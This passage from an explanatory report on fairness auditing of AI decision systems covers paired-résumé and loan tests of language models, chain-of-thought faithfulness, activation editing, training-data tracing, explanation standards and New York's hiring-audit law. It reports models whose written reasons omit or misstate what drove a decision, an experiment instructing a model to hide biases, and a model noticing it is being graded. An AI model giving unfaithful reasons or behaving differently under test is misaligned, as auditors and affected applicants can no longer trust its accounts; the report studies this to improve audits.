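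With the simple prompts, the racial gap in interview rates was about 2 points or less in four models with public weights. Adding details about Meta to the prompts raised the gap in one of them, Mistral Small 24B, from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. It also produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction in Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o.

Other changes to the prompt had effects that would have been hard to predict. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the measurable gap. Adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. That test used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone. The gap reached 12 points when averaged over the four instructions not to discriminate, and was as large as 15 for particular combinations of model, context and instruction.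 Whenever the context produced a gap, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gaps, but the gaps were similar in size after they removed it. An audit result for a language model therefore applies to a particular model and prompt, and an employer who changes the prompt needs to repeat the test.

### When one model gives several outputs

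A language model may also favour different groups in different tasks. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five models, mostly older ones, to estimate a salary, recommend ten jobs and write a short assessment. Each model did all three tasks once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert.

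The average salary estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. In the role of an ordinary recruiter, GPT-4o-mini estimated $899 more for men. The recommended jobs differed much less, though the models recommended management jobs slightly more often for the male versions. So a model could look nearly neutral in its job recommendations but biased in its salary estimates.

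The male and female résumés differed in wording as well as in names, honorifics and pronouns. The female versions contained words such as "empathetic" and the male versions words such as "decisive", because people often describe women and men in these ways. When the researchers varied the two kinds of cue separately on 300 résumés, the male wording raised the salary estimate in every case. The male name, honorific and pronouns raised it in three of the four models in the recruiter role and in one in the expert role. Where that effect was detectable, it accounted for about a third to three-fifths of the gap. The written assessments also described women as warmer, mostly because they repeated the résumé's wording.

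A cue can also fail to signal the intended group. Four models recognised the intended group in the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but in the Native American versions only 48% of the time and in the White versions 8%. Comparing the Black and White versions in this study is therefore closer to comparing a clear racial signal with a weak one.

### Developers' tests of chatbots

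In open-ended conversation, someone has to judge whether the differences between two answers are unfair. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) used another language model, GPT-4o, as the judge, so that researchers did not have to read private chats. The study examined how users' names affected responses across millions of real requests. GPT-4o found differences that reflected harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% for some subjects with older models.

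GPT-4o's judgments on gender matched those of human raters more than 90% of the time, but its judgments on race matched less often, so the results for race are less certain. The project's paper, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, covers six models and 66 kinds of task, and reports that reinforcement learning after the initial training substantially reduced these biases.

OpenAI used a smaller version of the test on GPT-5.6 in 2026. A user gives a typically male or female name and then asks for something, such as a fairy tale. OpenAI chose the test's 600-plus prompts because GPT-4o-mini had often given biased answers to them. It divides the rate of biased answers by ten to estimate the rate in ordinary use, so 2% on the test would become 0.2%. This assumes the prompts are still about ten times as likely as ordinary ones to produce bias. A newer model may have different weaknesses that these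 prompts could miss.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI searched GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning for signs that it was considering how it would be graded. It found them more often than with GPT-5.5 in some test suites, but very rarely in simulations of ordinary use. This is a good reason to base fairness tests on real requests where possible.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) applies paired prompts to political opinions, using 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Each pair asks for help with the same issue from opposite sides, such as an argument for the Democrats' healthcare policy and one for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two answers are equally helpful, detailed and well supported.

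| Model | Pairs graded even-handed | Tested with its developer's standing instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

The last column matters because Claude's standing instructions include guidance on political balance, and Anthropic found that such instructions can noticeably change the results. The ranking therefore compares products as configured, not just the underlying models.

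Because a Claude model graded its own answers, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample as a check. The two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% between human graders in a similar exercise. They disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite, neutral answer that did not do what the user had asked. Graders can also agree on a standard that is wrong. Unlike two résumés that differ only in the name, two opposing political arguments may have unequal evidence behind them, in which case equally well-supported answers would be misleading.

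Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias, and that its test covers mainly US politics and single exchanges. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* instead scores answers to realistic, open-ended questions for several kinds of bias that the company had observed in its models. Scores from the two tests are not directly comparable.

### Do the written reasons mention the attribute?

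Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. If that text were faithful to what led to the decision, an auditor could read it to find out why the model decided as it did. Auditors can test for faithfulness with paired prompts, such as two job applications that differ only in the candidate's name. If the decision changes with the name, a faithful chain of thought should mention the name or what it suggests about the candidate.

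Karvonen and Marks made this check on Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often. They found 63 résumés for which changing the demographic signal changed the decision. None of the written reasoning included race or gender as a factor. Searches of the reasoning from three other models also found no mention of either.

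Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, extended the check to attributes that nobody had chosen in advance. They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, including hiring decisions on Karvonen and Marks's résumés. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model reads about 30 applications and suggests attributes that might affect decisions.
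2. It rewrites many applications in pairs, with each attribute made stronger in one version and weaker in the other.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and explains its reasoning.
4. McNemar's test checks whether the attribute shifts decisions, and another model checks whether the reasoning cites it.

The researchers call an attribute an "unverbalized bias" if it shifts decisions significantly and the reasoning mentions it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decisions differ. They use "bias" to mean any systematic shift, fair or not.

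Claude Sonnet 4 approved one loan application and refused another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The reason given for the refusal was that the applicant's debt was too high, while the reason given for the approval was that creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the pairs where the decision changed. A refused applicant who read only their own explanation would have no way to notice that religion had affected the decision.

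The loan tests found these shifts that the reasoning mostly left out:

| Favoured version of the application | Models affected, out of seven | Size of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Female applicant | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 points |
| More proficient English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 points |
| More formal tone | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 points |
| Minority ethnicity | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 points |
| Minority religion | 1 | 3.7 points |

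The second row could matter more than the fourth to some minority applicants. English proficiency is a likely proxy for being an immigrant. A model might therefore favour minority names in a paired test and still disadvantage immigrants in practice, and an auditor who tested only names would miss this.

In hiring, the shifts were about 3 to 5 points, smaller than the 6 to 12 that Karvonen and Marks found. Arcuschin and colleagues attribute the difference to their models reasoning before deciding. Their results also show that models sometimes do mention race. When race was signalled in one way, Claude Sonnet 4 cited race too often for it to count as an unverbalized factor. Two versions based on names shifted the model's decisions by 3.0 and 3.7 points, and it rarely mentioned race in either case.

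Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mentioned demographics the most openly. Of 30 unverbalized biases in the other six models, 27 did not qualify as unverbalized biases in Grok. Ten were ruled out because Grok's reasoning cited the attribute and 17 because the effect was not significant, so openness explains only part of the difference.

A model's reasoning can mention an attribute and still misrepresent its effect on the decision. In the loan tests, Grok's reasoning sometimes described demographic details as irrelevant to the financial decision, which Arcuschin and colleagues count as a mention. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) sorts reasoning by whether it relies on the biasing factor, dismisses it or leaves it out, and counts only the first class as faithful. This stricter rule is better for judging explanations, because if changing an attribute changes the decision,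 a statement that the attribute was irrelevant is false.

Logical reasoning does not guarantee an unbiased answer. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) labelled 257 chains of thought from tests of gender bias. The reasoning was about equally coherent whatever kind of answer it led to, and some logically correct reasoning ended in a biased answer. Openly biased statements were only one of several patterns that accompanied biased answers.

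Arcuschin and colleagues tested their method by instructing a model to favour particular attributes and hide that it was doing so. The method caught 34 of 40 hidden biases, and correctly set aside all 40 that they had told the model to state openly. But it can only find attributes that its first step suggests, and some of the rewritten applications may have changed more than the intended attribute. Even so, its results and those of Karvonen and Marks show that a model's written reasons are weak evidence that a protected attribute played no part in its decision.

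### Editing the model's internal signals

An analyst with access to a model's weights can test directly whether the model's internal representation of race or gender affects a decision. As the model processes a résumé, each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to a direction in the space of these numbers, and activations lie further along that direction when the concept is present.

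Karvonen and Marks located such directions using a separate set of invented scenarios. At each layer, they averaged the activations for prompts about White people and for prompts about Black people, and took the difference between the averages. They did the same for men and women. After rescaling, each direction is a vector *u* of length 1. They then changed the activations *v* at every layer and every word as the model read a résumé:

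*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*

Here ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is the position of *v* along the direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. Suppose the averages are 4 for the White group and 2 for the Black group, so *b* is 3. A résumé at 4.4 moves down by 1.4, and one at 1.9 moves up by 1.1. Both end at 3, so the model can no longer use that direction to distinguish them.

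The edit reduced the gaps in all four models with public weights, usually to under 1 point and always to under 2.5. It also worked when the only racial cue was membership of the alumni network of a historically Black university such as Howard or a mostly White one such as Georgetown. This is good evidence that the gap came from an association with race, because the researchers had found the direction using different cues in different texts.

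The conclusion is stronger than one from feature attribution or written reasons, because the researchers changed a suspected cause and observed the result. The direction may still carry something else that the invented scenarios linked with race. Editing any direction in this way might also narrow the gap, and repeating the edit on randomly chosen directions would help to rule that out.

The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 0.10 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.48 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.11 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.71 for Gemma 3 12B. Deleting the directions left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers, so the researchers moved activations to a midpoint instead. An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan on smaller models removed about half of the racial bias and did not carry over well to new prompts.

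The edit concerns direct use of race and gender, as do the paired prompts used to measure its success. It would not help members of group B whom the lender's model refused because of their postcodes.

### Searching the training text

None of this explains why a model learned to favour one group. To find out, an analyst would want to see the training data, which developers of leading models describe only in general terms. OpenAI, for example, says it trained GPT-5.5 Instant on "diverse datasets" that include public information from the internet. Even a detailed public summary would not let an analyst search the data for a particular phrase.

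Few large language models have public training data. The best known are the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. *Dolma* (2024) presents a public collection of three trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and OLMo-1B, a small model trained on it. EleutherAI's Pythia models also have a published training collection. The developers of the Llama, Gemma and Mistral models release the weights but not the training text.

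An analyst can search the text if it is public. In 2023, Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced What's In My Big Data, a set of tools for counting and searching text in collections of this size. An analyst could use tools like these to count how often Black and White names appear near words such as "engineer", much as Girrbach and colleagues counted men and women in LAION-400M. The result would be a correlation between the data and the model's behaviour.

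*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) works in the other direction, from a model's output back to its training text. It looks for the longest passages of the output that appear word for word in the training data, then ranks the documents that contain them by how closely their wording matches the output. It searches an index that lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow it. Each step halves the part of the list left to search, so searching three trillion positions takes about 42 steps.

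A match between a model's output and its training data shows that the model was trained on the passage, but not that the passage caused the output. Suppose a model rejects a candidate as "not a good cultural fit", and the phrase appears in 4,000 training documents. The model would probably write the same thing if any one of them were removed. It might also have put the phrase together from parts it learned elsewhere. To establish a cause, researchers would need to estimate what the model would do without particular documents, which influence functions and other training data attribution methods aim to do.

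OLMoTrace can also miss a true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. It did well on snippets of seven tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 29.7 to 45.3 points below a rival method for how high it ranked the true source, because each new name interrupted the match. Stereotypes are similarly hard to trace, since thousands of documents can express the same one in different words.

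Tracing a model's output to training documents by matching text works worst for the yes-or-no answers that fairness audits handle best, because those answers contain no distinctive text to match. An explanation has to account for the difference between the model's answers to two nearly identical résumés, and the documents responsible for that difference may share no wording with either answer.

### Several tools on one model

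No single hiring study discussed here combines all of these methods, but two of them overlap on the same models.

| Model | Paired prompts | Written reasons | Internal editing | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12B and 27B) | Tested | Tested | Tested | Not public |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Tested | Tested | Weights not public | Not public |
| OLMo | Possible | Possible | Possible | Public |

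Karvonen and Marks found that realistic context produced racial and gender gaps in Gemma 3, and that editing the model's internal directions for race and gender nearly removed them. Arcuschin and colleagues later found that Gemma 3 27B favoured women by 5.0 points in hiring and that Gemma 3 12B favoured African American names by 3.3 points. The models' written reasoning mostly did not mention these preferences. The two studies used different prompts, so their figures do not describe exactly the same behaviour. Even so, the internal directions that Karvonen and Marks edited are a likely cause of the preferences that Arcuschin and colleagues measured.

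The paired-résumé tests do not show how the models acquired the preference. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes this as a general problem, since researchers know little about how developers' early choices lead to unfairness in use. An OLMo model would be a good one to study because its developers have published the training data and saved copies of the model from different points in training. Researchers could run the same paired résumés on each copy, find the stage at which the preference appears, and examine the data the model was trained on at that stage.

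## Why do some standards count data and fairness as kinds of explanation?

The invented lender could publish three facts about its original postcode rule: the rule refuses everyone outside the prime postcodes, the lender's repayment records cover only people it approved, and the rule approves 60% of group A but 30% of group B. Under UK guidance, all three could be part of an explanation. International and US documents on AI mostly put them under separate headings, and only the first is clearly an explanation as those documents use the word.

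### Six types of explanation in the UK

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) oversees data protection in the UK, and the Alan Turing Institute is the national institute for data science and AI. Their joint guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, is for organisations that use AI to make or support decisions about people. One chapter, *What goes into an explanation?*, lists six types of explanation:

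- **Rationale:** the reasons for a decision, in non-technical language
- **Responsibility:** who developed and manages the system, and whom to ask for a human review
- **Data:** what data the organisation used for the decision, and to train and test the model
- **Fairness:** what the organisation did to avoid bias, and whether it treated this person equitably
- **Safety and performance:** what it did to make the system accurate, reliable, secure and robust
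- **Impact:** how it considered the system's effects on the person and on society

Each type has two parts. A process-based explanation shows that the organisation followed good practice when it designed and used the system. An outcome-based explanation clarifies one particular decision. For three of the types, the lender might write:

| Type | Process | Outcome, for a refused applicant from group B |
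|---|---|---|
| Rationale | We chose a model with one input so that staff could understand it | Your postcode is not prime |
| Data | Our repayment records cover 900 loans, all to people we approved | We took your postcode from your application form |
| Fairness | We compared approval rates and found 60% in A and 30% in B | We would also have refused an applicant from A with your postcode |

In the fairness row, the process part covers a fairness audit and the outcome part covers a flip test. The ICO suggests using the flip test to show whether a similar person of another ethnicity or gender would have received the same decision.

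The guidance divides fairness into four components: the dataset, the design, the outcomes and the way staff use the system. The ICO notes that dataset fairness "will overlap with data explanation", since both cover whether the data represent the people affected. The lender's statement that its records cover only approved applicants belongs in both explanations. Design fairness also overlaps with the rationale explanation, because it includes checking the trained model for hidden proxies and checking whether the correlations the model relies on are justifiable.

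### Explaining as justifying

The ICO starts from a dictionary definition of an explanation as the "details or reasons" that make something clear, and "details" is broad enough to include facts about data and fairness. The more important reason for including them is the guidance's stated aim of "justifying a particular result to the individual whose interests are affected by it". To do this, an organisation has to make its reasoning clear and show that everyone involved in developing the system acted responsibly. Evidence about the training data and about results for different groups is relevant to whether the organisation acted responsibly, even though it doesn't describe how the model reached a decision.

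The weakness of this approach is that an organisation justifying itself has a reason to choose the most favourable facts. The guidance lists trust and reassurance among the purposes of an explanation, and suggests that an organisation can build trust by proving that it treated a person the same as others like them. The lender could truthfully tell every refused applicant in group B that it did so, because it also refuses members of group A with the same type of postcode. This might reassure them, but the lender would still approve group A twice as often as group B.

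The guidance also lets an organisation demonstrate fairness by showing either that its results are similar across groups or that it reached them without relying on protected characteristics. The original lender passes only the second test, and the lender that approves 300 extra applicants from B passes only the first, so each could choose the test it passes and call the result a fairness explanation. The guidance partly addresses this by suggesting that organisations state which formal definition of fairness they chose and why.

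The ICO also lists helping people challenge decisions as a purpose of fairness explanations. A refused applicant from B would need the approval rates to do this. The guidance includes the results of fairness testing among the things to explain, but it lets organisations leave out some of the six types of explanation, depending on the decision and the audience, so an applicant might never see the rates.

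The guidance advises on good practice. The ICO and the Turing Institute describe it in *The basics of explaining AI* as "not a statutory code of practice". The ICO put it under review after Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but still listed it on its *Artificial intelligence* page in June 2026.

The ICO published draft guidance on automated decisions on 31 March 2026, as the law firm Stevens & Bolton (2026) reported in *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The ICO's impact assessment (2026) describes the draft as clarifying concepts in the new Act, such as what counts as a solely automated decision. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, the ICO advises against "overly-technical or complex explanations" of algorithms in the draft, and the consultation ran until 29 May. An ICO code of practice on AI also seems to be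 coming, since Privacy Laws & Business (2026) included an article on what to expect from it in *UK Report November 2026*. The six types of explanation could therefore change.

### The international definition

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) published TS 6254, a joint technical specification on AI explainability, in September 2025. In the introduction, ISO/IEC (2025) accepts that "data analytics tools and fairness frameworks" can help people understand how AI systems behave. But it calls these tools and frameworks complementary to explainability methods for models, and says that describing them is outside the document's scope. INCITS, a US standards committee, has adopted the specification unchanged.

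ISO/IEC defines explainability as a property that lets a given audience understand "the reasons for the system's behaviour". An explanation expresses one of two kinds of reason in a way people can understand:

- **Rationale:** information on which the system based its decisions. For a single decision, it identifies causes that affected the decision process.
- **Justification:** information that would be enough to choose a particular decision, whether or not it affected the system.

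Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who has a postcode outside the prime areas and three unpaid loans. "Your postcode is not prime" is a rationale, because the lender's model used the postcode. "You have three unpaid loans" could be a justification for the refusal, even though the model had no information about loans.

"Justification" has a much narrower meaning here than "justifying" does in the UK guidance. The approval rates of 60% and 30% are not a sufficient reason to refuse a particular applicant, so they are not a justification in the ISO/IEC sense, but they are important for judging whether the lender can justify its decisions in the UK sense.

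The ISO/IEC definition of "behaviour", however, is broad. It includes "a statistical property of the complete set of decisions", so it covers the 30-point gap in approval rates as well as each refusal. On a natural reading of these definitions, the gap is something to explain, and dataset analysis gives part of the reason by showing that applicants from A are twice as likely to have a prime postcode. A fairness audit measures the gap but gives no reason for it, so dataset analysis has a better claim to be a form of explanation, although ISO/IEC does not draw this conclusion.

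The specification's table of contents suggests that the boundary is not strict. It includes a section of about one page on "data explanation", compared with about nine pages on methods that explain a model after training. Another section, on "empirical analysis methods", lists fine-grained evaluation and error analysis as approaches to explainability. In machine learning, fine-grained evaluation usually means measuring performance separately for different kinds of case. If the lender sorted its cases by age or sex, it could produce the same table of error rates as a fairness audit.

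The exclusion of fairness frameworks therefore seems to concern choosing and using fairness measures more than breaking results down by group. A developer who compares error rates between groups to find a fault is doing something close to what the specification covers, while an auditor who compares the same rates to decide whether the groups have equal opportunity is using a fairness framework.

ISO/IEC also distinguishes explainability from transparency, which it defines as communicating appropriate information about a system to the people concerned. That information can include data sources and labelling protocols, so much of what goes into a datasheet counts as transparency. ISO/IEC covers transparency in a separate document, 12792 (ISO/IEC, 2025). By contrast, ETSI, a European standards organisation, has one specification with sections on both explainable AI and data transparency.

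### Separate standards for bias and data

An earlier technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021), covers dataset analysis and fairness audits together. Its section on data bias discusses issues such as labelling, unrepresentative samples and missing inputs. The next main section, on assessment, discusses measures such as demographic parity and equality of opportunity.

A newer specification, TS 12791, published in October 2024, sets out what organisations should do about bias in systems that classify people or predict a number. Its final draft (ISO/IEC, 2024) requires two kinds of test. Static testing examines the data without running the system, and dynamic testing runs the model and then the whole system to see how well each performs for different groups.

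For the static tests, an organisation must measure data quality for each group at risk of unwanted bias, using a process from ISO/IEC 5259, a separate series of data quality standards. It has to check whether the data represent the cases the system will meet in use, and whether missing values are spread evenly across groups. The lender would fail the first check because its loan book contains only people from prime postcodes, while its applicants come from everywhere. If it counted unknown repayment outcomes as missing values, it would also fail the second, because 40% would be missing in A and 70% in B.

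These checks need group labels, even if the model must not use them. In the draft's example, a credit model is trained without gender or first names, but the organisation can keep gender in a separate record and use it only for testing. If the training data have no group labels, the organisation must add them for testing whenever it can identify the group from the available data.

The draft also covers data and models that an organisation buys. Data suppliers must explain where the data came from, how they checked its quality and how they labelled it, unless the law prevents this. If they withhold anything, they must disclose how much and justify withholding it. An investigator who cannot see the training data would at least learn that something was withheld.

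### A duty to explain differences between groups

ISO/IEC covers bias in separate documents, but the final draft of one of them, TS 12791, still requires a kind of explanation. When a system is less accurate for some groups than for others, the organisation must tell the people concerned and "provide an explanation for the difference".

In the lending example, a decision is correct if the lender approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would not:

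| Correct decisions | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Prime postcodes | 480 of 600 (80%) | 240 of 300 (80%) |
| Other postcodes | 200 of 400 (50%) | 350 of 700 (50%) |
| All applicants | 680 of 1,000 (68%) | 590 of 1,000 (59%) |

The lender's decisions are correct 9 percentage points more often for A's applicants than for B's. Explaining this difference takes all three tools. The audit measures it, and the model's rule shows that decisions depend only on postcode. The application data show that more of B's applicants live outside the prime postcodes, where the rule is right only half the time.

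In practice, the lender knows only the first row, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Its records show 80% accuracy in both groups, so it would not know there was a difference to explain. The data checks matter more here than the duty to explain, because they could reveal that the loan book leaves out everyone the lender refused.

The draft also lists explainable AI among the techniques for dealing with bias. It suggests using explanations of a model's predictions to detect and monitor bias, and to trigger corrections automatically. Because explanations alone could miss a gap like the original lender's, automatic monitoring would also need to track each group's results.

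### The US framework

The US standards agency NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, with "explainable and interpretable" separate from "fair, with harmful bias managed". Explaining and documenting the model is one task in the framework, and evaluating fairness and bias is another. Information about training data falls mainly under a third characteristic, "accountable and transparent".

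Under the three schemes, the lender's facts fall into different categories:

| Fact | UK guidance | ISO/IEC | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender refuses people without a prime postcode | Rationale explanation | Explanation | Explainable and interpretable |
| Its repayment records cover only people it approved | Data and fairness explanations | Transparency, data quality and bias | Accountable and transparent, and relevant to fairness |
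| It approves 60% of A and 30% of B | Fairness explanation | Bias | Fair, with harmful bias managed |

In 2021 NIST published four principles for explainable AI. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, the people who receive these explanations should be able to understand them, and the explanations should accurately reflect how the system works. The fourth principle is that the system should operate only in the conditions it was designed for and only when its confidence in its output is high enough.

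None of these principles requires equal results for different groups. "Your postcode is not prime" gives a reason, is easy to understand and accurately describes the lender's rule, so it satisfies the first three even though B's approval rate is half of A's. This is a good reason to list fairness separately, because otherwise a clear explanation could make an unequal system look trustworthy.

The fourth principle is harder to apply without dataset analysis. A model trained on the lender's loan book would have no examples from outside the prime postcodes, so there would be little basis for confidence in its predictions about applicants from other postcodes. An explanation of a single refusal would not reveal this unless it included facts about the training data.

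### The European drafts

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have also separated bias from data quality. Their draft standard *prEN 18283* covers the assessment and treatment of bias, and their draft standard *prEN 18284* covers the quality and governance of datasets.

The two drafts are divided by purpose, but they overlap. The bias draft covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system, and bias from choices about algorithms. The dataset draft includes ways to measure whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct. The missing outcomes in the lender's records would be relevant to both.

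The bias draft is meant for use with the EU's AI Act. According to its abstract, it covers bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". This wording could give companies considerable influence over what they test. If the lender specified only that approved applicants should repay equally often in both groups, it would find no unwanted bias, because the rate is 80% in each. The standard's detailed requirements and the law would determine whether that test was enough.

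### Why the categories differ

Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "explain". The ICO's stated aim is for organisations to justify results to the people affected, while ISO/IEC's is for people to understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. An organisation can use evidence of good data practices to justify itself even if that evidence doesn't explain any decision.

The intended audience also matters, but a wide audience does not by itself require a wide definition of explanation. The UK guidance focuses on the person affected by a decision, but also covers staff and auditors. ISO/IEC TS 6254 is meant for a similarly wide audience, including developers, users, auditors, regulators and people subject to decisions.

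The ICO and ISO/IEC may still have different reasons for how they organise their advice, although this is an inference, as neither body gives them. Someone refused a loan may want to know about the reason, the data and fairness together, as the users in the IBM interviews did. A regulator that wants organisations to answer that person has good reason to cover all three in one guide. A standards body writes mainly for organisations, which can give separate documents to their data, testing and design teams.

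ISO/IEC says that people in different roles need different explanations. A developer may need details of how a system works, while a loan applicant may benefit more from knowing what they can change. ISO/IEC accepts that an explanation for the applicant can put comprehension and control ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings. Such an explanation may be more useful, but an auditor should still check how faithful it is for each group.

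Standards may also separate the subjects because fairness is easier to test against a fixed requirement than explanations are. Under the final draft of TS 12791, acceptance criteria "shall be testable", and criteria for outputs must be numerical. Suppose the lender had to approve at least 60% of the people in each group who would repay. It would pass for A, at 71%, and fail for B, at 41%. Two auditors with the same outcome data would reach the same result, but they might disagree about whether an explanation was clear.

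ISO/IEC does not give testability as a reason for separating the documents, and the contrast in testability is only partial. TS 6254 defines "behavioural accuracy" as how well the decisions implied by an explanation match the system's actual decisions. This is much the same as fidelity, which an auditor can measure as a percentage. It also defines "simulatability" as people's ability to work out the output in their heads using the explained criteria. Researchers can test this by asking people to predict what a system will decide. Some fairness questions are hard to test, such as whether postcode is a justifiable basis for lending.

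A simpler explanation is how standards bodies divide their work. ISO/IEC already excluded data analytics and fairness frameworks when it proposed the project that became TS 6254, and said in the purpose statement that the document would refer to other publications on those methods if necessary. This suggests that ISO/IEC wanted to keep the project manageable and avoid duplicating other work, though it did not say so explicitly.

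The same group of experts produced separate documents on explanation and bias, so the separation did not come from giving the subjects to different groups. The cover of a draft of TS 6254, on explanation (ISO/IEC, 2025), and a catalogue entry for TS 12791, on bias (ISO/IEC, 2024), both list working group 3 of the ISO/IEC AI subcommittee, which works on trustworthiness.

The narrower meaning of explanation is more useful for finding the cause of a disparity, because an investigator who calls the approval rates an explanation can easily forget to find out why they differ. The broader UK approach is better for a person deciding whether to challenge a refusal, as long as the organisation includes its results for each group.

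## Which of these tools does the law require?

New York City requires employers to publish how automated hiring tools treat different groups, but not to explain why. US credit law and EU data protection law entitle people to an explanation of a refusal, but not to the approval rates for each group. The EU's AI Act covers data, group results and explanations, though most of the relevant duties won't apply until December 2027.

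### Audits without explanations

Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to New York City employers that use automated tools to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring and promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets this description if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. The employer must have an independent auditor test the tool every year. It must also post a summary of the results online and tell candidates which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

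New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires auditors to calculate selection rates and impact ratios by race and sex. For tools that score candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median, as Gerchick and colleagues explain.

Scoring above the median can be a poor guide to who gets an interview. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 55 of the men and 45 of the women score above the median. The published audit would contain only the impact ratio based on those scores, which for women is 0.45 ÷ 0.55 = 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.05 ÷ 0.15 = 0.33.

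The law doesn't set a pass mark for the audit. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ* confirms that employers don't have to take any specific action based on the results, although other discrimination laws still apply. Auditors don't have to examine the training data, explain any gaps they find, or test for discrimination by age or disability.

Suppose the invented lender used its postcode rule to choose among job applicants in New York, and A and B were racial groups. It would publish selection rates of 60% and 30% and an impact ratio of 0.50. Its notice to candidates might mention that the tool considers where they live. But the lender would not have to link the use of location to the gap in selection rates, or tell any rejected candidate that postcode was the reason.

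If an employer has too few past decisions for a meaningful test, the auditor can use other data. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of the audit reports they collected used such "test data". In some cases the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores are about equal across groups, so such an audit would find little disparity however biased the tool was.

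### Compliance in New York

In the law's first months, 155 students checked 391 employers' websites as if they were looking for work (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*). They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

These low numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit may not be using such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law. Two employers could use the same model and have different duties if one gives its output more weight than the other. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases like these, where an outsider cannot tell a violation from an exemption.

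Some employers may also have done an audit without publishing it. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a single violation that lasts a year, while a discrimination case over a bad result could cost much more. The published audits are therefore probably a favourable sample. In the 13 distinct audits that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of a larger collection of audits. The two figures are compatible because each audit reports many ratios.

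In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement up to June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

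The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. This matters because a job applicant who doesn't know that an employer uses a tool has no reason to complain about a missing audit. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits, so their firm would gain from stricter enforcement.

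According to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, the department now has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a larger budget, more staff and an interest in algorithmic decisions. The firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The audits will probably stay the same for now, since the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) includes no plans for new rules on hiring tools before July 2027. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

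### Reasons for refusing credit

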